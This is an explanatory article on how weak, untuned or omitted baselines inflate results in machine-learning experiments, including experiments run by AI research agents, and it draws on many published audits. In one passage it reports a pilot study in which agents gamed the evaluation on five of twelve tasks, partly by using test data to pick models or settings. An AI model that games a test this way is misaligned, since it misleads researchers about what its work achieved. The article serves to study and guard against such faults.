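# Weak, untuned and misconfigured baselines in experiments run by AI agents

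## What a baseline is for and how a weak one inflates a result

In machine learning, a baseline is a method that researchers compare a new method against. Its score represents what was possible without the new idea, so the evidence that the idea works is usually the difference between the two scores. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives logistic regression, an old statistical technique that predicts a category from a weighted sum of the inputs, as a possible baseline for a deep neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control, which is the role of the untreated group in a drug trial.

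AI systems now run many of these comparisons. A research agent is a language model with tools that plans, codes, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, stages and stopping rules. The agent usually reports that the new method beats the baseline. That claim means little if the baseline was weak, meaning that it scored lower than the same method, or an equally available one, would have if somebody had chosen it and run it with care. Human researchers were using weak baselines long before agents were, and agents often start from those researchers' papers and code.

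### What each comparison can settle

An experiment can compare a new method with a trivial predictor, a simple baseline, the best existing method, or the new method with one part removed.

A trivial predictor is a rule that learns almost nothing, such as always predicting the most common class. Its score is the starting point for judging other models. Suppose 80% of the patients in a data set are healthy. The rule "always answer healthy" is right 80% of the time, so a model with 81% accuracy has learned very little, even though 81% looks good on its own.

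A simple baseline is a cheap, well-known method: linear regression, say, or boosted trees (many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before), or a majority vote over several answers, or plain random sampling. If one of these matches the new method, the problem did not need the new method. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, turn that test into a number:

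strength = (s − t) / (m − t)

where s is the simple baseline's score, t the trivial predictor's and m the new method's. A strength of 0 means that the simple baseline does no better than the trivial rule, and a strength of 1 means that it equals the new method. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, in which human researchers had proposed a deep-learning method. The median strength was 0.955, and on 12 of the tasks the automatic baseline equalled or beat the published score. "Simple" is a little generous, since the prompt asked only for a reasonable model and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural-network library. Still, each script had 30 minutes on ordinary processors and no pretrained weights, so the baselines were cheap.

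A claim of progress needs a comparison with the best existing method, often called the state of the art. The code for that comparison is often a problem. Running an existing method requires a reference implementation, which may be the original authors' release, a library version or a rewrite, and these can score differently. Some researchers copy the previously reported score instead of rerunning the method. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) describes this as common practice in relational learning, a branch of machine learning, and warns that the copied scores often come from evaluation set-ups that do not match.

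An ablation removes one part of the new method and holds everything else fixed, so any fall in the score measures what that part contributed. Because ablations compare the method only with reduced versions of itself, every part can raise the score while the full method still scores below a baseline such as boosted trees.

### The agent's loop, and where the baseline goes wrong in it

*Rehearse* (2026) describes the simplest form of the loop, in which the agent suggests a change to the code, trains the changed version in full, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Fortune (2026) reported on AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's version, in which the agent may edit only one file, works on a single metric, and has a fixed time limit for each experiment. In code evolution, a similar method, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the search keeps those that score better.

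*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system built at Sakana AI and several universities that runs the loop as part of a whole research project. The system starts with the baseline. People either supply a code template that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm or let the agent write the starting code itself. The baseline can already be weak at this point, because the chosen method may be poor or new code may contain a mistake that lowers the score without causing a crash. The stage ends when a basic prototype runs successfully, so a badly chosen learning rate would not hold it up.

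Next the agent tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that are chosen before training rather than learned during it. The tuning budget is the number of configurations the agent tries or the compute it uses to try them. In The AI Scientist, this stage ends once the training curves converge and the code has run on at least two data sets. The agent then tests its research ideas, and may continue until it has used up the compute for that stage. These rules require the baseline to be stable, but they don't require the agent to put as much effort into tuning it as into the new idea.

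Ablations follow, and then the write-up. *EvoScientist* (2026) divides its experiments into the same four stages: initial implementation, tuning, proposed method, and ablation. Neither system has a stage for running rival methods. The AI Scientist does search the literature, but to discard ideas too close to existing work and to write the related-work section. A simple method may therefore never be tested if nobody placed it in the workspace.

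*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) starts its agent from a published paper and its code, both chosen by people, which removes much of the danger of a badly written baseline. The improvement stage, set to 50 iterations, ends when a bug-free version scores above the baseline, so a baseline that scores lower than it should makes the stage easier to finish.

The number of attempts matters too. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the baselines' results are already in the log when the loop starts, and the agent then typically makes 50 to 200 attempts at something better. Karpathy's fixed time limit would not remove that difference, because it equalizes the time each run gets but still allows one baseline run to be compared with as many as 200 attempts by the agent.

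### Splitting a reported gain

Write m for the new method's score, b for the score that the paper reports for the baseline, and b* for the score that the same baseline reaches with a proper configuration and equal resources. Then

m − b = (m − b*) + (b* − b)

The left side is the reported gain. On the right, m − b* is the new method's lead over a properly run baseline, and b* − b is the baseline shortfall, which owes nothing to the new idea. (Where a lower score is better, the signs flip.)

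Suppose a paper reports that a new classifier scores 84.0 and the baseline scores 81.0, a gain of 3.0 points. If the baseline then gets the same search over settings that the new method had, it scores 83.6. The new method is still better, but only by 0.4 points. The other 2.6 points, or 87% of the reported gain, came from tuning the baseline less than the new method.

Suppose the paper also left out boosted trees, which score 84.3 on the same data. The new method trails them by 0.3 points, which reverses the claim, and anyone who wants the best score should use the trees. This can happen even if every number in the original paper is accurate. The last column of the table places each comparison on the scale of Ellington and colleagues, assuming that a trivial predictor scores 70.0.

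| Compared with the new method (84.0) | Score | New method's lead | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline as reported | 81.0 | +3.0 | 0.79 |
| Same baseline, properly run | 83.6 | +0.4 | 0.97 |
| Omitted simple method | 84.3 | −0.3 | 1.02 |

More tuning can raise b*, so its value is meaningful only when stated with the budget that produced it. The usual standard is a matched budget, in which both methods get the same tuning, compute, data and information. Bista asks for at least as much care and compute for the baseline as for the proposed method, and points out that an unfair comparison can also make a good method look weak. If the new method was left untuned, m is too low and the split understates what the idea added.

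Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, came close to measuring the split directly. They studied human-designed methods that improve a language-model agent by having a model rewrite its prompts, stored skills or memories over many rounds. The baseline is the agent before any rewriting. For each gain, they added to the baseline the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible. Across 27 pairs of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, that sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain. In the terms used here, the baseline with that sentence had a b* most of the way up to m. The 90% figure needs some care because the sentence typically exploited a flaw in the test, such as a grader that credits only one answer format. When they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

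A baseline can also match its paper exactly and still be weak. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents 20 scientific benchmarks, each with a baseline from ordinary human research whose published score people had reproduced and two reviewers had checked. They measured progress as the percentage change from that score, (m − b)/|b| when higher is better. By this measure, the example above would show a gain of 3.7% against the reported baseline and 0.5% against the properly run one. At least one agent beat the published best on every benchmark. For all three agents whose methods the researchers analysed, hyperparameter tuning was the most common strategy, and ideas specific to the scientific problem were rare. On one task, detecting cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the published detector with another existing one, Faster R-CNN, and raised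 the score from 16.5 to 30.4. A new cone detector compared only with the published 16.5 could therefore show a gain of 13.9 points without outperforming an existing method.

### Faults in the baseline and faults elsewhere

A weak choice of baseline compares the new method with one that informed researchers would not expect to do well. Omission means leaving out a method, often a simple one, that would have matched or beaten the new one. Unequal tuning or compute gives the new method a longer search, a larger model or more training than the baseline. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning, lists a difference in how researchers select the models as one way baselines can end up "weak". Wrong configuration means running the baseline with a bug, an unsuitable setting, an outdated version or different data handling.

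Unequal tuning and wrong configuration show up in b* − b, so rerunning the baseline exposes them. Choosing a weak method as the baseline, or omitting a stronger one, can leave that difference at zero, because the baseline in the paper may already be running as well as it can. The fault then appears only when someone adds another method to the comparison. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, tuning substantially improved published baselines and also changed their ranking, so anyone who picks the strongest baseline from untuned scores may pick the wrong one.

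Random variation between runs can also inflate a result. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the same code scores differently with different random seeds (the numbers that fix those random choices). A loop that keeps whatever scored higher will keep some lucky runs, which raises m but not b. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), where agents developed a player for the game Hearthstone Battlegrounds, the best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to select it but lost 0.7 on unseen ones. An agent can also select the highest score at the end of a project, by reporting only the run that did best on the test. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) includes a check for this in papers by AI scientist systems.

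Reported leads are often small enough for luck to matter. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers by developers of agent-improvement methods and found a median lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competitor. None of the results came with an estimate of variance. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size takes about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, a test of work with spreadsheets, and about 23 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Some agent frameworks have a check for chance variation built in. The one in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures how much the metric varies between seeds before it credits any improvement, then reruns the best result on new seeds. Repeated runs don't correct a weak baseline, however. Running each method in the worked example a hundred times would narrow the error bars but leave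 the 2.6-point shortfall unchanged.

Leaked test data can also inflate a result, even when the baseline is sound. Researchers hold back some data to test a finished model, and a leak gives the model, or the process that selects it, information that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a hospital model for predicting sepsis that used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, although doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after the diagnosis. In *Build, Don't Play*, a search over copies of the game seemed to add 23.6 points to the Hearthstone agents' rate of first-place finishes, but the copies included the state of the random-number generator, which exposed the game's real future. Improving the baseline would not have uncovered this leak. With fresh random numbers, the gain was −0.65 ± 1.14 points.

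Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot on 12 tasks with the original research code and data, and agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of them, in some cases by using test data to help choose the model or settings. For the main study, the researchers kept the test set out of the agents' reach and had a separate agent do the scoring. Their audits then flagged no runs.

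## Neglected baselines in human machine-learning research

Complaints about weak baselines are older than deep learning. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat, Webber and Zobel, 2009) reviewed a decade of work on ad hoc retrieval, the task of finding the documents in a collection that answer a new query. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, summarise its finding that researchers kept comparing their methods with the same weak baselines, so the many improvements they reported added up to very little. Suppose ten papers each report a 2-point gain, and the original baseline scores 30. The best score would now be 50 if each paper had started from the previous paper's method, but it may still be 32 if all ten started from the original baseline.

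Later audits put numbers on the problem in other fields. All of them examined comparisons that human researchers had made.

### Tuning the old model as well

In 2017 the LSTM, a neural network from 1997 that carries a memory along the sequence, was a common baseline for predicting the next word in a text. Newer designs had outperformed it in published results. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned the LSTM and two of its successors with the same automated hyperparameter search and the same size limits. The successors were the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. The tuning took a lot of computation, with about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM.

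Melis and colleagues scored the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has left to choose from, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, the best earlier LSTM in their comparison had scored 69.0, the highway network 65.4 and NAS 62.4. After tuning, with 24 million parameters each, the LSTM scored 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. The LSTM moved from last to first, and its 1.4-point lead over NAS was larger than the 1.0 point they considered a reliable difference.

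The LSTM also did best on a second collection, Wikitext-2. On a third, where the models predicted characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied and NAS did clearly worse. None of them matched the best published score there, probably because each had trained for only about a tenth as long. Across all three collections, Melis and colleagues concluded that the designs are closely matched and that most of the apparent differences came from how people had trained them. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017), written at about the same time, got an LSTM down to 57.3 on Penn Treebank, so the result doesn't depend on one team's set-up.

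Almost all current large language models use a later design, the Transformer, but the baseline problem has persisted. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a 2025 replication of seven papers on improving the reasoning of language models. Those seven papers had reported scores for the original models that were much too low.

Baselines have also been neglected in image classification with very little training data. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared eight specialised methods from 2017 to 2021 with an ordinary classifier on six data sets, including satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting. They tuned every method's hyperparameters separately on each data set, using 100 or 250 trials. The ordinary classifier averaged 67.9% accuracy. Only one specialised method, Harmonic Networks, did better,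 at 68.7%, and the next best specialised method reached 64.9%.

Most of the earlier papers had trained this classifier with default settings that had proved useful on large data sets. On one of the six data sets, with 50 training images per class, typical defaults give about 46% accuracy and the best settings about 58%. This 12-point gain came from tuning only the learning rate, the batch size, the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small) and any settings specific to a method.

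*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found the same thing over a longer period. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which helps with image search and face verification. Its two classic training objectives, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, go back to 2006. Many later papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses and one variant on three image collections, using the same network throughout, 50 rounds of automated tuning for each loss and ten final training runs.

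Accuracy plotted against year of invention was nearly flat from 2006 to 2019. On photographs of birds, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy in one of the two scoring set-ups, with a correct first match for 68.1% of images. It trailed the best loss by about 3 to 4 points on cars and on products, so the newer methods had brought some progress, but far less than a doubling of accuracy.

### Recommender systems

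Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles based on what people chose before. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers, published at four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018, that each proposed a deep-learning method for producing a short ranked list of suggestions. They could reproduce the results of seven. They then compared those seven methods with simple baselines: recommending items similar to the ones a person already chose, recommending what similar people chose, taking a short random walk through the network of users and items, and recommending the most popular items to everyone.

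The neural methods ran with the settings reported as best in their original papers, and each simple method was tuned over 35 settings. Six of the seven neural methods failed to beat the simple ones consistently. The most awkward case was Collaborative Memory Networks on data from the review site Epinions. The test hides one item that each user chose and checks whether it appears among the top five suggestions. The neural method succeeded for 42% of users. Recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded for 54%, but the original paper had not included this trivial baseline.

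The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20%, but its advantage shrank against a well-tuned linear method from 2011. On Netflix ratings, Mult-VAE scored 0.3756 and the linear method 0.3745 on the measure both had been tuned for, although Mult-VAE kept a clearer lead on other measures. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) later extended the audit and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

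*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) showed that comparisons can go wrong even when papers share the same data and test. It studied MovieLens 10M, a collection of film ratings on which researchers had reported steady progress for five years. The usual baseline was matrix factorization, which gives every user and every film a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The score is the root-mean-square error, which measures how far predictions are from the actual ratings, so lower is better.

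Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version of matrix factorization, and the best new method, from 2017, had reached 0.7634. Rendle and colleagues reran the Bayesian version and got 0.7633. They then lowered the error to 0.7485 by adding the date of each rating and the lists of who had watched what, both ideas from about a decade earlier. Those lists included which films a user had rated in the test data, though not the ratings themselves. Rendle and colleagues say that removing this information made the results only slightly worse, and the 0.7633 result doesn't depend on it.

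Three of these audits contain enough numbers to compare the gain researchers reported with the baseline shortfall, b* − b. For both, a positive value in the table means an improvement.

| Comparison | Baseline as published | New method as published | Reported gain | Baseline re-run | Baseline shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and highway network, perplexity (Melis and colleagues) | 69.0 | 65.4 | 3.6 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
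| Bayesian matrix factorization and the best new method, rating error (Rendle and colleagues) | 0.8197 | 0.7634 | 0.0563 | 0.7633 | 0.0564 |
| Ordinary classifier and "full convolution", % accuracy on a small part of ImageNet (Brigato and colleagues) | 26.4 | 31–32 | about 5 | 45.0 | 18.6 |

In every row the shortfall is at least as large as the gain. The comparison is a little unfair to the new methods, because more tuning can help them too. In the re-run, the highway network improved to 62.2 and full convolution to 36.6, but both still did worse than their baselines. Rendle and colleagues did not re-tune the new recommenders and acknowledge that those might improve too. The image figures come from different random samples of ImageNet, so the last row is only approximate.

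### Simulating fluids and predicting genes

In the physical sciences, the baseline is often a conventional numerical method rather than another machine-learning model. Engineers have spent decades writing numerical solvers for the equations of fluid motion, so a neural network is useful here mainly if it produces an adequate solution faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that compared the two on speed and found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat a standard solver. They judged the baseline to be weak in 60 of those 76 papers (79%), doubtful in 2 and fair in 14.

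McGreivy and Hakim checked whether studies followed two rules. The first is to compare the network and the solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers usually create their training data with a slow, very accurate solver, then time the network against that solver. But a solver runs faster on a coarser grid, though its answers are less accurate. If the network is also less accurate, the proper baseline is the solver on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that without this rule, one could report that a solver on a coarse grid is orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid.

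The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation being solved, since the best solvers can be orders of magnitude faster than poor ones. Some papers included a good baseline but didn't report it prominently. In three of them, the abstract gave the speed-up over a weaker solver, while a stronger one appeared in the results section or the appendix.

These verdicts are the judgements of two specialists, but they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and they tested some verdicts by repeating the results of ten papers, mostly highly cited ones on simple geometries, with a stronger baseline. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the neural network. Papers with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller improvements. A very large speed-up in this literature was therefore a reason to check the baseline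 first.

Biologists have found the problem in a newer area, where several groups have trained neural networks to predict how switching a gene off or turning it up changes the activity of many other genes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models (large models trained in advance on broad data) and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines, and found that none of the seven outperformed them. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found a simple baseline that outperformed the leading deep-learning models.

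*Systema*, a framework for testing predictions of how altering a gene changes a cell's gene activity, includes a simple baseline. It averages gene activity across all the altered cells in the training data and predicts that same average for every new gene. Across ten data sets, simple averages like this performed about as well as three established methods, including GEARS. The original paper, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, had used three comparisons for single genes: an earlier deep-learning model, a calculation that spreads the effect through a network of genes, and the assumption that nothing changes. Assuming no change is easy to beat if altered cells have a lot in common, because it misses the shared response that the average captures.

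The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that many benchmarks agreed with the negative result for foundation models, but that several more recent ones found measures on which these models do perform better. It considers the question open. Practice has changed in the meantime. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* tests a newer method against the linear baseline of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, and *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* includes averages, linear regression and small neural networks from the start.

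Weak comparisons persist in science more widely. Ellington and colleagues used automatic baselines to test journal articles published between January 2024 and September 2026.

### What papers disclose about tuning

Readers usually judge whether a baseline was weak by looking for a description of how it was tuned. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, checked how many of 56 papers included one. The papers used deep learning to predict or locate bugs in programs and appeared at leading software-engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022.

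Forty-one papers (73%) discussed tuning the new model. For the baselines, 78% of the papers gave no information about tuning, 94% did not give the ranges of settings searched, and none gave the best settings found. Of the 36 papers with a working repository, 35 included code for the new model, but three quarters left out the code for the baselines.

Mukhtar and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation doesn't prove missing tuning. But they find the omission odd, because tuning several modern baselines on several data sets can take days or weeks, and people tend to mention work of that size. They suggest as an alternative that some researchers tuned only their own model. The other audits make this plausible. Brigato and colleagues compared published baseline scores with their own and found the gap that undertuned baselines would produce.

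A detailed paper can still omit a setting that affects its results. Musgrave and colleagues found a 2019 metric-learning paper that did not mention that its code froze part of the network during training. According to a note in the code, this added 2 points on the bird photographs. Many improvements reported in that field were only a few points, so anyone who rebuilt the baselines from the paper alone could have accidentally given the new method much of its lead.

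### Why the fault persisted

Researchers had published warnings about neglected baselines since at least 2009, and the remedy was known, but they had little incentive to apply it. A conference paper needs something new, and a better score for an old method doesn't qualify. Rendle and colleagues compare MovieLens with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran until 2009 and rewarded any reduction in the error of film-rating predictions, whatever the method. Contestants therefore kept improving plain matrix factorization, and its published error on the contest's public test fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That drop is slightly larger than the leading entry's improvement in the year between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes, from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

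Netflix and MovieLens were both standard benchmarks with clear rules, but on MovieLens, where the reward was a publication, the baseline scores stayed wrong for years. Rendle and colleagues did not re-run anything on the Netflix data, so this part of their argument relies on the published record, and two benchmarks are a small sample. Still, the methods that had worked best in the Netflix contest turned out to work best on MovieLens too, which suggests that the contest's results were the sound ones.

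The demand for novelty also affects how authors explain a gain. Lipton and Steinhardt describe papers that propose several changes at once without ablations, when only one of them may have raised the score. The real cause may be something less novel, such as better data preparation or a longer search over settings. Their example is the LSTM case, in which authors credited new network designs with gains that came from tuning. Such mistakes produce wrong rankings and also lead other researchers to build on the design without learning about the settings that produced the gain.

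Lipton and Steinhardt also speculate about why reviewers let this through. The field had grown quickly since about 2012, which may have made experienced reviewers scarce, and a reviewer who rejected a flawed paper with strong numbers had no assurance that anyone would fix the flaw before the next submission. They suggest that attention from the press and investors may have added to the pressure. McGreivy and Hakim have some data consistent with this account. In only 4 of their 82 papers did researchers report that the neural network lost to the standard solver. Since the network lost in seven of ten re-runs, even in a sample chosen by hand, one would expect more than four such reports unless researchers tend to leave their failures unpublished.

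Some of the imbalance can arise without a bad motive, because people who invent a method tune it over the months they spend developing it. Melis and colleagues noticed that their search helped the highway network much less than the LSTM. They thought the most likely reason was that the network's inventors had already tuned it well, which they regard as almost unavoidable when developing a model. Brigato and colleagues saw the effect directly when they re-ran the new methods and baselines from three earlier papers. The new methods' scores changed by about −0.5, −2 and +5 points, while the baselines' scores rose by about 12, 6 and 18.

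Once a low baseline score is published, other authors can copy it. In metric learning, some of the poor figures for the classic contrastive and triplet losses seem to go back to a single 2016 paper. That paper trained the contrastive loss on only half as many pairs as there were images in each batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. It also set the triplet loss's margin, which controls how far apart different images should end up, to 1, although the best value is usually near 0.1. According to Musgrave and colleagues, most later authors cited these results instead of implementing the losses themselves.

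A weak method can spread from paper to paper as a baseline, just as a weak score can. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several recent recommender papers used a 2017 method, neural collaborative filtering, to represent the state of the art. When they tested it, simple baselines beat it on one data set and a linear method beat it on the other. An author who compares a new neural network only with neural collaborative filtering can report progress even if the new network performs worse than methods from 2011.

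Some neglect of baselines may be justified, because careful comparisons take time and computing power, as the 1,500 trials for one LSTM show, and high standards might delay unusual ideas. Lipton and Steinhardt take this objection seriously, citing the paper that made deep learning famous in image recognition. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But its results were so strong, and its experiments took so much computing, that waiting for the ablations might not have been worthwhile. This defence is reasonable for a very large gain but weak for a lead of a few points, which a neglected learning rate can produce by itself.

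A bigger search doesn't always fix a weak baseline. Many of the MovieLens papers followed accepted practice by searching over hyperparameters and reporting statistical significance. One reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, but low variation between runs doesn't show that the baseline was set up well. Rendle and colleagues argue that running a baseline well takes experience with the method, which a parameter search can't replace. Somebody has to decide which ranges to search, whether to extend them when the best value lies at the edge, and whether settings found on a small model will suit a large one. Other choices are never part of the search, such as whether to centre or shuffle the data, how to choose the starting values, and whether to stop training early. A newcomer may not know that these choices exist, and experts may think them too obvious to write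 down.

In their own experiment, they tried only eight settings for ordinary, non-Bayesian matrix factorization, combining four strengths of the penalty on large weights with two learning rates. All the values were close to ones that had worked in the Netflix contest. With 512 numbers per user and film, the error was 0.7720. Other researchers had published errors of 0.803 and 0.8256 for essentially the same method.

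## Weak comparison methods and missing simple ones

A poor choice of baseline can spoil a comparison before anyone trains a model. An agent may test its idea only against the code it started from, or against an old method that newer ones outperform, or it may never try a simple method that would have been good enough. People who build research agents make the same mistakes when they test their own systems, and most of the available measurements are about those tests.

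### What agents compare with

Miyai and colleagues submitted papers written by an early version of Jr. AI Scientist to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems act as both main authors and reviewers. The AI reviewers liked the ablations but listed "No Comparison with Other Methods" as a serious gap. Each paper had compared its idea only with the published method that the system had been told to improve. The conference rejected the papers. Miyai and colleagues accepted the criticism and replied that a wider comparison would require choosing suitable rival methods and reproducing them accurately, which they considered beyond autonomous systems at the time, so a person would have to help.

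People had also chosen the baseline papers, partly for reasons unrelated to how strong the methods were. Miyai and colleagues wanted the original authors' permission and experiments that needed little computing. One of the three baselines, LoCoOp, is a 2023 method that helps an image classifier notice pictures that belong to none of its categories. Beating LoCoOp in 2025 shows that it can be improved, but a method published in between might already have done better. The reviewers also complained that the gains were small, which makes it easier for an untested method to match or exceed them. Like The AI Scientist, the system looks up related papers to check that its idea is original, not to find methods to compare against.

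Agents have become more capable since then. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, an agent got Faster R-CNN to work on the Mars images. This shows that agents can now run an established competing method, at least sometimes, but they may still not consider including one.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes an agent-written paper about how the steps of a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another. The agent's paper neither cited nor compared against ShapleyPipe, a very similar existing method, so readers couldn't tell whether the work was new or any better. According to the same study, many agent-written papers compare mainly with older or easier baselines and overlook the most closely related recent work.

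*The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports a controlled experiment on a related question, how AI scientist systems choose datasets. The researchers invented a puzzle in which a program must decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. They built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and listed them in random order under meaningless names, each with a best-known score that was lower for harder datasets. Two systems then had to choose four datasets from the list in each run.

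Agent Laboratory explicitly chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it picked the first four on the list. Removing the scores hardly changed this share (79.6%). The AI Scientist v2 named datasets in only 350 of 1,000 research plans, and 47.1% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the scores, that share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from random choice.

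The experiment provides little direct evidence about baselines, because the best-known scores came with the datasets and neither system had to choose a comparison method or get a rival's code to run. The AI Scientist v2 also did not seek easy comparisons, since the datasets it preferred had the highest scores to beat. But the results show that the order of a list, or a number printed beside a name, can influence a choice that should depend on the research question. If agents choose baselines the same way, they may simply use the first method that comes up. This is a guess, and both systems ran on models that are now well out of date.

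The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes made up a dataset when its plan didn't specify one. Earlier methods have no scores on a new dataset, so the agent's paper can only compare against baselines the agent ran itself.

### Random sampling against code evolution

Code evolution gives a language model its best programs so far and asks it to rewrite them. A simpler method is to ask the model for the same program many times and keep the best answer, but builders of code evolution systems have often left out this comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that automatically rewrite code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None had been compared with a random search given an equal budget, even though earlier audits in this field had found that simple methods beat most of the neural ones.

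Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple alternatives to code evolution. Random sampling sends the model the same prompt each time. In sequential sampling, the model writes 20 programs per round, and after the first round the prompt includes three programs from the previous round. These are drawn at random from those that ran successfully, so a high score doesn't improve a program's chances of being chosen.

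They mainly compared against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system from Sakana AI. Such systems choose which programs to rewrite based on both score and diversity. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings, compared with three for sequential sampling and none for random sampling. The comparison came partly from Sakana AI itself, where Gideoni did some of the work as an intern and Risi is employed.

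The first test used nine mathematical problems on which Google DeepMind had demonstrated AlphaEvolve, its code-evolution system. In one, a program must place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method had a $20 budget for calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

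All three methods tied on two of the problems. On the rest, sequential sampling won four and lost three against ShinkaEvolve, which is close to a draw, while random sampling won two and lost five, a moderate loss. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have changed some of the results. But they had adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive at its defaults, which is more care than many authors take over a baseline. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

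They ran similar comparisons on ALE-Bench LITE, a set of hard optimization problems, and on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where the comparison was with AIDE, an agent designed for such competitions.

| Task | Budget per method | Opponent | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
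| Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimization problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The Kaggle row shows a limit of plain sampling. First drafts there almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both simple methods. Even then, random sampling lost eight times out of ten. Sequential sampling matched AIDE, so showing the model earlier programs clearly helped, even without selecting them by score.

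### Hints that look like a better method

Code-evolution systems usually come with a prompt, which can contain a good deal of expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result, a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommendations for particular optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three runs with a bare description of the problem.

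With only three runs each and four successes in total, chance alone would produce a split this uneven 40% of the time. But if the effect is real, a comparison in which only one system gets the hints may be measuring the effect of the hints rather than a difference between the systems. Gideoni and colleagues say that many papers use different prompts for the methods they compare, often because the rival's score comes from an earlier publication.

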